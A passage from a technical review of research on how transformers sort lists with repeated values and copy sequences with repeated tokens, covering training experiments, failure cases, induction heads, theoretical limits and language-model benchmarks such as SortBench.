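to the logit of $x$. The highest of these belongs to the correct output, with or without ties.

The OV table for the numbers 0 to 50 has rank 50, so it can't pass through fewer than 50 dimensions without loss. One head has only 48 dimensions, but the two heads together have 96. At the last step the correct number leads its neighbours by only $0.5/19.5 \approx 0.026$, so a lead of 2 logits requires multiplying the whole table by 78. The architecture allows weights that large, and they would also outweigh the direct path from the current token to the logits.

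Qi and Zhong also provide evidence from training. Their one-head causal model sorted all its test lists with ties once they made its queries independent of the current token. The single attention layer without positional encodings that Gatmiry and colleagues describe remains an exception when list lengths vary. The fixed-length models with positional embeddings probably skip repeats because they were trained on lists without repeated values.

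## Small models trained on lists with ties, and where they still fail

Small transformers trained on lists with ties output repeated values, which the next-larger rule would skip. They can output a run of six 8s correctly, but sometimes switch to the next value one place too early or too late. Qi and Zhong published wrong outputs from two such models and analysed what each had learned.

The causal and bidirectional models are the ones introduced earlier, each with one attention head, about 15,000 parameters, and no feed-forward layer or layer normalisation. The causal model sorts ten digits one at a time, and the bidirectional model sorts up to ten digits all at once. Qi and Zhong trained the models on 5,000 to 10,000 batches of 1,024 lists and lowered the learning rate by hand from 0.001 to 0.0001 whenever the loss stopped falling.

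### Why uniform sampling was not enough

When Qi and Zhong drew every digit uniformly, the causal model did badly on lists such as one with five 0s and five 1s. Near the middle of the output, it often predicted 0 instead of 1 or vice versa.

Such lists hardly ever come up under uniform sampling. There are 45 pairs of digits, and each of the ten places can hold either digit of a pair. Leaving out the two lists that use only one of the digits, the chance of exactly two different values is

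$$\binom{10}{2}\,\frac{2^{10}-2}{10^{10}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Of the 5.12 million lists in 5,000 batches, about 24 would have exactly two different values. The chance of a list having five 0s and five 1s, in any order, is 252 in ten billion, so the training data would most likely not include one. A list of uniformly random digits has about 6.5 different digits on average, so ties were common in training, but only 1.6% of such lists contain any digit five or more times.

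Qi and Zhong's replacement sampler draws each list from a limited set of digits. Two-thirds of the time, it picks a random probability $p$ and adds each digit to the set with probability $p$, trying again if the set is empty. Otherwise, it picks two random digits and uses every digit from the smaller to the larger as the set.

With this sampler, about 13% of ten-digit lists have exactly two distinct values, some 29,000 times as many as before. About one list in 500 consists of five 0s and five 1s. The rule that allows a whole range of digits also favours close values, so the set {8, 9} comes up 5.5 times as often as {0, 9}. A drawback is that about a tenth of the sampler's ten-digit lists consist of a single repeated digit, and only ten such lists exist.

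### Results, and a million further tests

Qi and Zhong tested models on 4,000 random lists and on 4,000 "hard" lists from the new sampler.

| Model | Mean loss | Lists sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional | 0.0003 | 100% in the initial tests |
| Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% random, 96.8% hard |
| Causal, clipped loss | – | 99.5% random, 97.1% hard |
| Causal, fixed query | about 0.0003 | 100% |

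A list counts as correct only if every output is right. For the causal model, this score is the same under teacher forcing and free-running generation, because the model receives the same tokens in both modes until its first mistake. The causal model gets 98.6% of lists right, and almost every random list contains a tie, so it handles most ties correctly.

After the bidirectional model's perfect score, Qi and Zhong generated a million more lists with the new sampler and found two that the model sorted incorrectly. A test of 4,000 lists would almost certainly have missed a failure this rare.

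The test of a million lists could easily have missed either of the two failing lists, and it may have missed others. Under this sampler, those two lists, in the exact order in which they appeared, have expected counts of only about 0.7 and 0.8 in a million draws. There are 184,755 multisets of one to ten digits, so testing one list for each would take little compute. But that would not show that the bidirectional model sorts every ordering correctly, because its query at each position includes the input digit at that position.

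### Four wrong outputs

Qi and Zhong printed both of the bidirectional model's failures and two examples from the causal model. The table lists the inputs in sorted order, with "9 × 7" standing for seven 9s. The last two columns give the difference between the input and output multisets.

| Model | Input | Output | Lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional | 0, 9 × 7 | 0, 5, 9 × 6 | one 9 | one 5 |
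| Bidirectional | 8 × 2, 9 × 8 | 8, 9 × 9 | one 8 | one 9 |
| Causal | 1 × 5, 9 × 5 | 1 × 5, 8, 9 × 4 | one 9 | one 8 |
| Causal | 8 × 6, 9 × 4 | 8 × 7, 9 × 3 | one 9 | one 8 |

Every output is in order but has exactly one wrong element, next to where the correct list changes value. On the lists of 8s and 9s, one model switches one position too early and the other one position too late. In the other two cases, the model outputs a number that isn't in the input.

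The next-larger rule doesn't explain any of these errors, since it would move on from the 8s after one copy. The order-statistic rule, which computes the $k$-th smallest value directly from the input, explains them better. It gives every number in the vocabulary a score, whether or not it is in the input. With five 1s and five 9s, when the first 9 is due, the score rises by ½ for each step from 1 to 9. The 9 therefore scores only ½ higher than the 8, and a small inaccuracy can put the 8 first. Qi and Zhong noticed that the 9 also had a high logit in this case. The bidirectional model's 5 is harder to explain this way, because the exact rule scores the 9 higher than the 5 by 2.

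Lists with only two values are also hard for a model that follows the rule approximately. Suppose a list has six 8s and four 9s, and the model has output all six 8s, so the first 9 is due. The 8s together contribute −6 to the difference between the scores of 9 and 8, and the position contributes 6.5, so 9 scores ½ higher. If the model gives each 8 about 9% too much weight, the 8s contribute −6.54 and the model outputs a seventh 8. The errors add up because every copy of a digit has the same error, whereas in a list of many different digits, some would carry too much weight and others too little, so the errors would partly cancel. This explanation is inferred from the rule, and Qi and Zhong did not measure these weights on the failing lists.

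Lists with exactly two values already made up more than a tenth of the bidirectional model's training data, yet the researchers thought that adding more would probably remove its failures.

### Clipping the loss

For the causal model, Qi and Zhong tried changing the loss. They clipped the loss of each individual prediction at 0.02, so that the model would aim for good performance on all lists instead of perfection on some. The clipping has to be a lower limit,

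$$\ell = \max(0.02,\, -\log p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. An upper limit of 0.02 would stop training before it began, because an untrained model's losses are around 2.3 and would all lie in the flat part of the function. With a lower limit, a prediction stops affecting the weights once the correct token has a probability of about 98%. The remaining updates come from predictions that are still uncertain or wrong.

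Clipping reduced the failures on the 4,000 random lists from about 56 to 20. On the hard lists, failures fell only from about 128 to 116, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test lists. In a larger model, with vectors of length 300, accuracy rose from about 99.9% to 100%, as a few known failures disappeared and no new ones appeared. Qi and Zhong say they don't know whether clipping works in general or they were lucky.

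### Two rules in one causal model

The causal model's worse performance surprised Qi and Zhong because its task looks easier. Its lists always have ten digits, and it can use its own earlier outputs. They think it does worse because those outputs draw it towards the wrong procedure.

In the bidirectional model's OV table, each digit contributes a roughly piecewise linear function that peaks at the digit itself, with the same slope for every digit. At most output positions, the model attends about equally to all copies of the digits 0 to 8, and its attention to the start token, relative to those digits, grows roughly linearly with the output position. These are the components of the order-statistic rule. The 9s get less attention, but the rule works without them. For the first output, the model instead finds the minimum by attending more to smaller digits.

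The bidirectional model could hardly have learned the next-larger rule, because its current token at each position is a digit from the unsorted list, which doesn't show what value the model has just output. In the causal model, the current token is the last output, so it could have learned either rule.

Qi and Zhong think the causal model learned a mixture of the order-statistic rule and the next-larger rule. When the current and attended tokens are both between 0 and 4, its attention is fairly even, as in the order-statistic rule. When both are between 5 and 9, it attends more to larger tokens than to smaller or equal ones, as the model trained on lists without ties did. They suggest that the next-larger rule is easier to start learning but harder to get right when lists contain ties, because the model must also learn when to repeat a value.

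In the QK table, the pattern of the next-larger rule appears early in training. The model then begins to shift towards even attention, succeeding somewhat in the rows for small digits but little in the rows for large ones. This order of events is some evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show that the early pattern caused the later errors.

Qi and Zhong got stronger evidence from an intervention. They made the causal model's query the same for every current token, so the last output could no longer influence where the head attends. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. The OV table showed piecewise linear contributions like those in the bidirectional model, with the separator now serving a similar role to the start token.

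The code for this intervention does more than hide the last output. It uses the same query vector at every position, so the attention scores can't depend on the output position either. The part of the order-statistic rule that grows with $k$ must reach the logits another way, most simply through the direct path from the positional embedding. The last output also remains in the model's context, and its embedding adds to the logits directly. So the experiment shows that a query based on the last output makes this model worse at sorting. It doesn't establish that competition between two rules is the reason, because a fixed query also makes the training problem simpler.

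Qi and Zhong write that they are "not 100% sure" that the causal model mixes the order-statistic rule with the refined next-larger rule, which counts how many larger elements remain. Elsewhere they say that their transformers didn't seem to be moving towards that refinement. They report only one model per condition. Gatmiry and colleagues found that different initial weights can lead to different sorting procedures, so repeated runs would make the comparison much stronger. Size also matters, since the causal model with vectors of length 300 reached about 99.9% without a fixed query or a clipped loss.

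### Longer lists and deeper models

Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained much larger models on lists with ties. Their main models have two layers, vectors of length 1,024 and no positional embeddings. The training lists had 2 to 20 numbers, drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 with replacement, and 80% of the lists had five numbers or fewer. About 15% of the training lists would therefore contain a tie. All the models reached 100% accuracy on new lists of the training lengths.

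The models were then tested on lists of 100 numbers. Such a list has about 63 different values on average, so about 37 numbers in the sorted output repeat the one before. A list of 20 has fewer than two such repeats on average. The longer lists are therefore also a severe test of how the models handle ties. Without extra help, every model sorted fewer than 1% of these lists correctly.

A second training task helped most. In it, the model receives a list and one of its elements and has to output the element that follows it in sorted order. With this task and 160 million training examples, a two-layer model sorted 52.4% of the lists of 100. Awasthi and Gupta then put more repeats in a tenth of the training lists by drawing each list of length $\ell$ from only $\ell/2$ different numbers. Accuracy rose to 92.6%, even though the training lists were no longer than before. Without the second task,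 the same change left accuracy close to zero.

Awasthi and Gupta also tested lists in which each chosen number occurs two, three, four or five times. The models trained with the second task remained stable on these lists, both in the share of fully correct lists and in the number of edits needed to correct an output.

In another extra task, the model received a list of two repeated numbers and had to name the rarer one. This practice at comparing counts made sorting worse than no extra task. Awasthi and Gupta do not explain why. One possibility is that the task compares the counts of two different numbers in the input, whereas sorting requires comparing one number's count in the input with its count in the output.

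Their proof that a two-layer transformer can sort makes that comparison. The first layer marks which tokens come after the separator. In the second, one head attends equally to all copies of the current value, counting input copies as +1 and output copies as −1, and so produces

$$\frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{in}} + m_{\text{out}}}.$$

Another head adds the next larger value with a small weight $\varepsilon$, and the model repeats the current value if the fraction is larger than $\varepsilon$. The printed proof omits the fraction's denominator and allows any $\varepsilon$ up to ½. But on [3, 3, 5], the fraction after the first 3 is only ⅓, so with $\varepsilon = ½$ the construction would skip the second 3. For a value that occurs $m$ times, $\varepsilon$ has to be below $1/(2m-1)$. The theorem still holds with a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the error affects lists with repeated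 values, the case that Awasthi and Gupta call the non-trivial part of the construction.

It is less clear whether their trained models work this way. After the second attention layer, the vector at an output token points to both that token's value and the next larger one, and the last feed-forward layer then removes the token's own value. Awasthi and Gupta illustrate this with the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, which has no tie. On a list with a tie, the layer would sometimes have to keep the token's own value instead.

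### Recent work on ties

No one seems to have repeated Qi and Zhong's experiments in 2025 or 2026. Urdshals and Urdshals and Gatmiry and colleagues both trained their sorters on distinct lists. Gatmiry and colleagues did allow ties in a related task, finding the smallest of 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 4,096, which is the first step of selection sort. Models that relied on one attention layer handled duplicates worse than those that used two. The researchers suggest this may be because many copies of the next-smallest value can together draw more attention than the minimum, a problem the softmax formula also predicts for sorters. But only about 3% of the training lists would contain a tie, so lack of practice with ties could also have contributed.

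The closest recent study, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), uses a different kind of model. Training gradually restricts these transformers, introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), to discrete choices, so that researchers can convert them into Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained them to sort lists of one to six values from 0 to 4. Only 325 of the 19,530 possible lists have no repeated values, so most contain ties.

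Their selected program sorted every list in its sampled test set correctly, but when given six 3s, it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. As in two of Qi and Zhong's examples, a number that isn't in the input replaced one copy of a repeated value. But here the correct output never changes value, so switching values at the wrong time can't be the cause.

Lee and colleagues tested models from five random seeds on all 19,530 inputs. Each model failed on 4 to 20 inputs, with an average of 11. If a model fails on 11 inputs, a test set with a random tenth of all inputs has about a 30% chance of including none of them.

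Lee and colleagues tried to fix the models by training them on more lists that contain many copies of one value. When such lists made up 45% of the training mixture, all five models sorted every list of six identical values correctly, but the average number of failures rose to 48. At 30%, it rose to 230. They concluded that the repeated difficult examples had pushed other inputs out of the training set. Qi and Zhong's sampler was less likely to cause this problem because they generated millions of lists.

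Lee and colleagues then kept a varied base of ordinary lists and added the difficult ones. One model trained this way sorted all 19,530 inputs correctly, while another seed failed on 68. Of about 30 retraining runs, only that one produced a model with no failures. When the researchers raised the share of difficult lists from 30% to 50%, every seed had failures again.

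## Copying lists in which tokens repeat

A sorter that has just output a 3 must either repeat it or move on to the next value. Copying raises the same problem without any ordering of values. In a copying task, the model receives a list and a separator and must output the list unchanged. One way is to find the most recent output token in the input and output the token that follows it there. This rule works on a b c d but fails on a b a c, because b follows the first a and c follows the second, and the rule doesn't specify which to output.

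### Induction heads

Transformers can carry out this rule with two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, marks each position with the token just before it. In a b c d, the position of c is marked with b. When the current token is b, the second head, called the induction head, attends to the position marked with b and copies the token there, which is c. This takes two layers because the marks must be in place before the induction head can search for them.

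Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, wrote the rule as a short program in RASP-L, a version of the RASP language restricted to operations that they expect transformers to learn easily. Their program always takes the first match. On a b a c, it outputs a, b, a, b without end, because b follows the first a and a follows b. A program that took the last match in the input would output a, c and stop.

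An attention head can also divide its weight among all the matches. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe an induction head that predicts tokens in proportion to how often they have followed the current one. If the current token $t$ has occurred $n(t)$ times before, and the token $s$ came next in $n(t, s)$ of those cases, the head gives $s$ the probability

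$$P(s) = \frac{n(t, s)}{n(t)}.$$

After the first output a, the formula gives b and c a probability of 1/2 each. Suppose the model outputs b and then a, both correct. There are now three earlier a's, two in the input and one in the output, and their successors are b, c and b. The formula gives b a probability of 2/3, although c is correct. A model that samples from these probabilities copies the list correctly one time in six.

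A model that always outputs the most likely token never copies the list correctly. If it chooses c at the first tie, it skips to the end of the list. If it chooses b, then b is the most likely token after every later a, by a margin that grows with each repetition.

For copying, Huang and colleagues count only matches before the separator. This raises the chance of a correct copy by sampling to 1/4, which is also the best chance a sorter has on [3, 3, 5] if it uses only its input and last output.

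### Matching on several tokens

A model can avoid some of this ambiguity by matching on more than one token. In a b a c, the pair "b a" occurs only once, so a model that matches on the last two tokens correctly outputs c after it. This rule fails on the list a b c a b d, because "a b" is followed by c the first time and by d the second. Matching on three tokens works for that list. For any fixed $n$, matching on $n$ tokens fails when the same $n$ tokens occur twice and are followed by different tokens.

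Runs of one token are a simple example. When copying 3, 3, 3, 5, a model that matches on two tokens finds "3 3" twice, followed once by 3 and once by 5, so the match doesn't determine the next token. The model has to match on three tokens, the length of the run. Sorted lists with ties contain such runs, so copying even a list that is already in order gets harder as values repeat more times.

In random lists, the necessary $n$ depends on the length $L$ of the list and the number of symbols $A$. If each token is an independent and uniform draw, the expected number of pairs of identical $n$-token sequences is

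$$\binom{L-n+1}{2}\,\frac{1}{A^{n}}.$$

For lists of 50 tokens this gives the following values.

| Tokens matched | 2 symbols | 10 symbols | 62 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 613 | 123 | 20 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 141 | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | about 0 | about 0 |

Matching on two tokens is enough for most lists drawn from 62 symbols, the number of letters and digits, but with only two symbols even matching on ten often isn't enough. Longer lists need longer matches. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of positions that could match by chance, so with two symbols a model has to match on about two more tokens. A model that learned the shortest sufficient match for its training lists would therefore fail on longer ones.

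Experiments by Jelassi and colleagues (2024) fit this account. According to Huang and colleagues, the experiments show that transformers can copy strings longer than those in training when no $n$-token sequence repeats in the input.

### Copying by position

A model can remove the ambiguity by using only the positions of tokens, not their identities. If the sequence is a list of length $L$, a separator and the copy, the next token to output is always $L$ places before the current position. For the list a b a c, $L$ is 4.

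| Current position | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | separator | a | b | a |
| Position to read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | a | b | a | c |

The current token is a at both positions 6 and 8, but the model reads from a different place each time, so it outputs b the first time and c the second.

If all lists have the same length, one attention layer with positional embeddings can copy a list with repeated tokens. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) notes that a transformer can copy strings of any fixed length by storing the matching pairs of positions in its weights. When lengths vary, the distance between a token and its copy changes from list to list, and the model has to work it out from the position of the separator. RASP-L programs can't do this calculation because they can compare two positions or move by one place, but can't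 subtract one position from another.

### Unique and repeated tokens in trained models

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues expected that models would struggle to learn a method of copying repeated tokens that works at every length. They trained models on short lists and tested them on longer ones. Their copying models had six layers, eight heads and vectors of length 512. For the unique-token task, they drew lists without replacement from 100 symbols. For the repeated-token task, they used only two symbols, so every list of three or more tokens contained a repeat. They counted a copy as correct only if every token was right, and reported the median of 20 runs.

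Models trained on lists of up to 40 tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly when no token repeated, but failed on lists longer than those in training when the lists were made up of only two symbols.

This comparison changes the number of symbols as well as whether they repeat. Lists of 50 tokens drawn with replacement from 100 symbols would almost always contain repeats, but a model could usually copy them by matching on two tokens. In the two-symbol task, by contrast, nearly every short sequence in a list of 50 recurs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lists with only a few repeats.

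The training data for the unique-token models also contained repeats, but across examples rather than within a list. Zhou and colleagues filled each window of 512 tokens with several independent examples, so a token in the current list had often appeared in an earlier example, followed by a different token. In that case, their printed program would take the first match and copy from the wrong example. A model trained this way has to favour the current example, for instance by taking the most recent match.

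Zhou and colleagues also tested sorting, but only on lists without ties, drawing the numbers without replacement from 100 values. Models trained on lengths of up to 35 or more did well on lists of 50. Their one-line sorting program uses the next-larger rule, so on [3, 3, 5] it outputs 3, then 5, then 0, its default when there is no larger token. They tested copying both with and without repeats, but classified sorting as an easy task based on lists without repeats.

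Zhou and colleagues' conjecture gives a reason not to expect models trained only on distinct lists to handle ties. One of its conditions for success outside the training data is that no shorter program matches the task on the training data but fails elsewhere. When the training lists are distinct, the next-larger rule is such a program. Zhou and colleagues used the condition for longer lists, but it applies to any input left out of training.

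Huang and colleagues made the same comparison with smaller models, training on lists of up to 50 tokens and testing on lists of up to 150. A model with two layers, one head and vectors of length 64 was enough for unique tokens. For lists of two repeated symbols, they used four layers, four heads and vectors of length 256. Copying generalised to longer lists when tokens were unique but was difficult when they repeated.

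The averages for both tasks include only runs that reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, so these models could copy lists of up to 50 tokens even when tokens repeated. They must have used more than single-token matching, but what they learned didn't work reliably on longer lists.

### What one set of weights can copy

Huang and colleagues also proved that one version of an idealised model they call a Limit Transformer can't copy arbitrary strings. A Limit Transformer applies one fixed set of weights to inputs of every length. This version can use position only through a pattern that repeats at regular intervals and through relations between nearby positions, such as "directly before".

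The proof bounds how much information about the input can influence the output. Because of the limits on position, the model's attention heads divide the input positions into a fixed number of groups, regardless of input length. The output half of the sequence depends on each group only through a combined total. Huang and colleagues show that a message of $C \log N$ bits can carry all these totals for an input of length $N$, where $C$ depends on the model but not on the length.

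But two symbols can form $2^N$ different lists of $N$ tokens, and a message needs $N$ bits to distinguish them all. If $C$ were 10 and the logarithm had base 2, the message for a list of 100 tokens would have about 66 bits, too few to identify the list. With a larger $C$, the message would still be too short for sufficiently long lists.

Huang and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't show why repetition in particular causes the difficulty, so they sketch a second one. Suppose the input contains a b, a long run of e's and another b, with arbitrary tokens before and after. While the model copies the run, it has to determine when to output the next b. No program in C-RASP, their formal language for tasks that Limit Transformers can perform, can do this reliably. The total number of e's isn't enough to determine where the run ends, because there may be more e's elsewhere in the list.

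The result means that some measure of an ordinary transformer's size or precision has to grow with the length of the list for it to copy repeated tokens. It does not rule out copying them at a given length. Copying unique tokens doesn't require this growth, because an induction head needs only the relation "directly before".

### Whether pretraining removes the gap

Large language models have many more layers than these small copying models and were trained on a lot of repeated text, so they might have learned to copy it reliably. Veitsman and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five examples of copying, followed by a string of 10 to 50 letters and digits to copy. The models copied the strings almost perfectly, even when characters repeated.

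Short strings of this kind may not be a demanding test. If the characters are uniform draws from all 62 letters and digits, only about a quarter of strings of length 50 repeat a pair of adjacent characters, so a model that matches on two characters would copy most of them correctly.

The researchers also made a harder test from 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. Each paragraph had about 500 tokens. They shuffled words within sentences, so meaning gave little help, and repeated some sentences up to four times, so long sequences recurred. They called a token ambiguous if it had more than one successor in the paragraph. When a copy departed from the original, the first error almost always followed an ambiguous token.

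In one example, the text ended with "tempora magnam." The model instead continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier in the text, and inserted 14 extra tokens. Single-token matching makes the same jump on a b a c.

The link to ambiguous tokens is less striking than it may seem. About 32 of the roughly 72 different tokens in a paragraph are ambiguous for the Llama models, but each of these occurs at least twice, so they probably fill much more than 32/72 of the positions. A fair comparison would use their share of positions, which Veitsman and colleagues don't report. They also don't report how often the models made errors, and they analysed only copies of roughly the right length.

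The same models copied 500 passages of similar length from recent research papers without a mistake. They can't be matching on single tokens alone, because ordinary English is full of ambiguous tokens. A word such as "the" can precede almost any noun. The models may match on longer sequences or rely on what makes sense in the passage. Both methods are less useful on the shuffled and repeated sentences.

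Veitsman and colleagues next fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on each copying task. Training sequences had up to 100 tokens, counting both the list and its copy, and test sequences had 101 to 200. The training loss reached zero in both tasks. On the longer sequences, the model copied unique tokens perfectly but repeated tokens less accurately, so pretraining and fine-tuning together had not removed the gap.

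They also tried a simpler task, where the model outputs only one successor of a token that occurs several times. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 found the successor of the first occurrence perfectly at the longer lengths but was less accurate for the last occurrence. C-RASP can express the first-occurrence version but not the last-occurrence one. So a model can learn to choose a particular match, but this isn't enough for copying a b a c, which requires the first match after one a and the second after the other.

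The researchers also disabled the induction heads, which reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy at copying lists of unique tokens to zero. They did not report the same intervention for lists with repeated tokens, so it's still unclear how these models copy such lists when they succeed.

### The place reached and the copies left

Copying and sorting both become ambiguous when a value repeats, but they need different information to resolve the ambiguity. The lists a b a c a and a c a b a contain the same tokens and the same adjacent pairs, each pair once. After the first a, the remaining tokens in both lists are two a's, one b and one c, but the next token is b in the first list and c in the second. Counts of the remaining tokens or pairs therefore can't determine the next token, and a copier has to track its position in the input.

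Sorted alphabetically, both lists become a a a b c. After outputting the first a, a sorter must output two more, and their positions in the input don't matter.

Huang and colleagues's limit on copying therefore doesn't extend to sorting with ties. For a fixed set of values, a message only has to contain the count of each value, which takes about $\log N$ bits per value. C-RASP can also express the procedure. Let $\text{in}_v$ be the number of $v$'s before the separator and $\text{out}_v$ the number after it. The next output is the value $v$ for which

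$$\text{out}_v < \text{in}_v \quad\text{and}\quad \text{out}_u = \text{in}_u \;\text{ for every } u < v.$$

This uses only counts and comparisons, which C-RASP allows. It is less clear whether Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L allows this. Its rules forbid comparing two separate counts, but their own program for finding the more frequent of two symbols does so.

Since C-RASP can express sorting with ties, Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that their idealised training procedure would eventually find a sorter that also works on lists longer than those in training. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training lists must be, and Huang and colleagues tested sorting only with distinct numbers. In practice, Awasthi and Gupta's sorters needed a second training task before they could handle much longer lists with ties.

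## Language models asked to sort or count repeated items

Large language models have read many lists with repeated items, so their training does not favour a rule that works only when all values differ. They may still leave out copies of an item, either because attention treats the copies alike or because any long list is hard to reproduce. To find out whether repeats cause the omissions, a tester has to give the same model lists with and without repeats, and score missing items separately from items in the wrong order.

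### Lists in which every item appears twice

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tests how well language models sort lists of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 items. Its basic tasks use whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, decimal numbers in the same range, and English words, all without duplicates. Six "debug" tasks use the same kinds of items. In three of them the list is already sorted, and in the other three every item appears twice. There are ten lists for each length and task, so each model had to sort 240 lists with duplicates. Models were told to return only the sorted list.

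Herbold scores order and faithfulness to the input separately:

$$\text{order} = 1 - \frac{U_P + U_N}{2}, \qquad \text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{I^+ + I^-}{2}.$$

$U_P$ is the share of all pairs that are out of order, and $U_N$ is the share of neighbouring pairs that are out of order. $I^+$ and $I^-$ are the numbers of added and missing items, divided by the length of the input. An item that occurs twice in the input must occur twice in the output. The total score is the mean of the order and faithfulness scores, multiplied by a validity score that is lower when the output isn't a proper list.

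A model can fail completely on ties and still get a high total score. Suppose it outputs each value of a doubled list only once, as the next-larger rule does. Its order score is 1, but half of the items are missing, so its faithfulness is 0.75 and its total score is 0.875.

The published averages are also hard to interpret because they combine the doubled lists with the already sorted ones. Herbold plots the doubled lists separately in an appendix, but the averages alone give a lower limit for their scores. No score can exceed 1, so if $A$ is the average over the six debug tasks, the average over the three doubled tasks is at least $2A - 1$. The table applies this limit to faithfulness. Its last column is calculated and ignores rounding.

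| Model | Distinct lists | Sorted and doubled lists combined | Lowest possible average for doubled lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| o3-mini | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.810 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.709 | 0.803 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.512 |

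GPT-4o and o3-mini were more faithful on doubled lists than on distinct lists of the same kinds of items. One possible reason is that a doubled list has half as many different items as a distinct list of the same length. Badly formed outputs may also explain part of the difference for GPT-4o, whose validity score was 0.954 on the distinct lists and 1.000 on the debug tasks. Herbold also concludes that duplicates didn't easily cause GPT-4o to make mistakes.

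The limit is too low to compare doubled with distinct lists for the other five models. It does show that the two Claude models and GPT-4o-mini didn't drop every second copy throughout, because that would have made their faithfulness on doubled lists 0.75. It doesn't rule this out for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, but both were unfaithful to distinct lists too. Llama's performance dropped sharply at 256 items on every task. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often reasoned for so long that it stopped following the instruction.

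### Items lost for other reasons

o3-mini, another reasoning model, did lose items on long doubled lists of English words. It also lost them on long lists of random letter strings, words with a three-letter prefix and very small decimal numbers, none of which contained duplicates. Herbold points out that all these items take many tokens to write. This could explain why words were harder than whole numbers, but it doesn't separate doubled words from distinct words, which need about as many tokens at the same length.

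The averages limit how bad the problem with doubled words can have been. Even if doubled words accounted for all the faithfulness lost on the six debug tasks, o3-mini's faithfulness on them would be about 0.946, the same as its average over the nine advanced tasks, which had no duplicates.

On the doubled lists, o3-mini's mean total score was 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000, at each length up to 16. It must therefore have sorted essentially all of these short lists correctly despite the ties, including lists about as long as those given to the small sorting transformers.

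Models sometimes lost faithfulness for reasons other than losing track of items. When o3-mini had to sort number words such as "three" alphabetically, it often converted them to numerals and sorted those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet altered words and decimal numbers in all three groups of tasks but reliably left whole numbers unchanged, so the kind of item affected its faithfulness more than repetition did.

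These results don't show whether a model can count repeated items, because every item in a doubled list occurs exactly twice. A model could use that pattern to write each value twice without counting. A list with five 3s and one 5 would require it to handle each value separately.

### Digits with many copies

An older experiment used lists of that kind. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023), in *Graph of Thoughts*, asked language models, mainly GPT-3.5, to sort 32, 64 or 128 digits from 0 to 9. Beyond a certain length, they write, the models couldn't sort such lists consistently "because duplicate counts do not match". Their error score adds the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order to the total mismatch in counts:

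$$\text{error} = \#\{i : b_i > b_{i+1}\} + \sum_{v=0}^{9} \left| m_{\text{output}}(v) - m_{\text{input}}(v) \right|,$$

where $b_i$ is the $i$-th output. For the input [3, 3, 5], the output [3, 5] has an error of 1 and [3, 5, 5] has an error of 2, because it has one 3 too few and one 5 too many. If a model applied the next-larger rule to 64 digits that included all ten values, it would output ten digits and have an error of 54.

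The experiment doesn't show that the duplicates made the task hard. Any list of more than ten digits must repeat a digit, so there were no lists of the same length without repeats to compare against. Besta and colleagues also report only the sum of the two kinds of error. In a list of digits, any lost or invented item produces a mismatched count, whatever caused the error. In a list of distinct words, a lost item would appear as a missing word.

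Their remedy was to have the model split the list into parts, sort each part, and merge the results. At 64 digits, this gave a median error about 83% lower than a single direct prompt. The parts were shorter and had fewer copies of each digit. A 16-digit part, for example, has 1.6 copies of each digit on average, compared with 6.4 in the whole list. Either length or repetition could therefore have caused the errors that splitting reduced.

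### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of 2026 models on sorting with ties. The nearest results come from other tasks. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, put lists of every tested length in chronological order without a mistake. With little reasoning, it did worse as the lists grew. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on copying strings of two symbols. Copying such a string requires a model to keep its place, while sorting it would require only counting each symbol.

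If ties do cause problems in a large model, attention is an obvious possible cause, because softmax averages identical tokens. Researchers have examined this in models that count repeated words.

### Ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small language models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. In a second list, "banana" replaced one "apple", so the correct answer was 9. A third prompt asked for the number of words in a list of ten different words. The table shows the models' answers. Items were separated by spaces unless the heading mentions commas.

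| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

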